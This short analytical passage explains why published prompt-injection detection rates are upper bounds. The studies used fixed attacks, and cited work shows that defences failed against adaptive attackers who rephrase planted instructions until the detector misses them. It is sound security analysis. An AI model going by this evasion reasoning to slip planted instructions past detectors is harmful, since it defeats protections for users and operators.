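Even the better figures are upper bounds, because both studies used fixed attacks. Liu cites 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues in which defences tested on fixed attacks failed against attackers who adapted to them. An attacker who plants an instruction controls its wording as well as its length, so even after every bypass is closed, they can still look for a phrasing that the detector misses.
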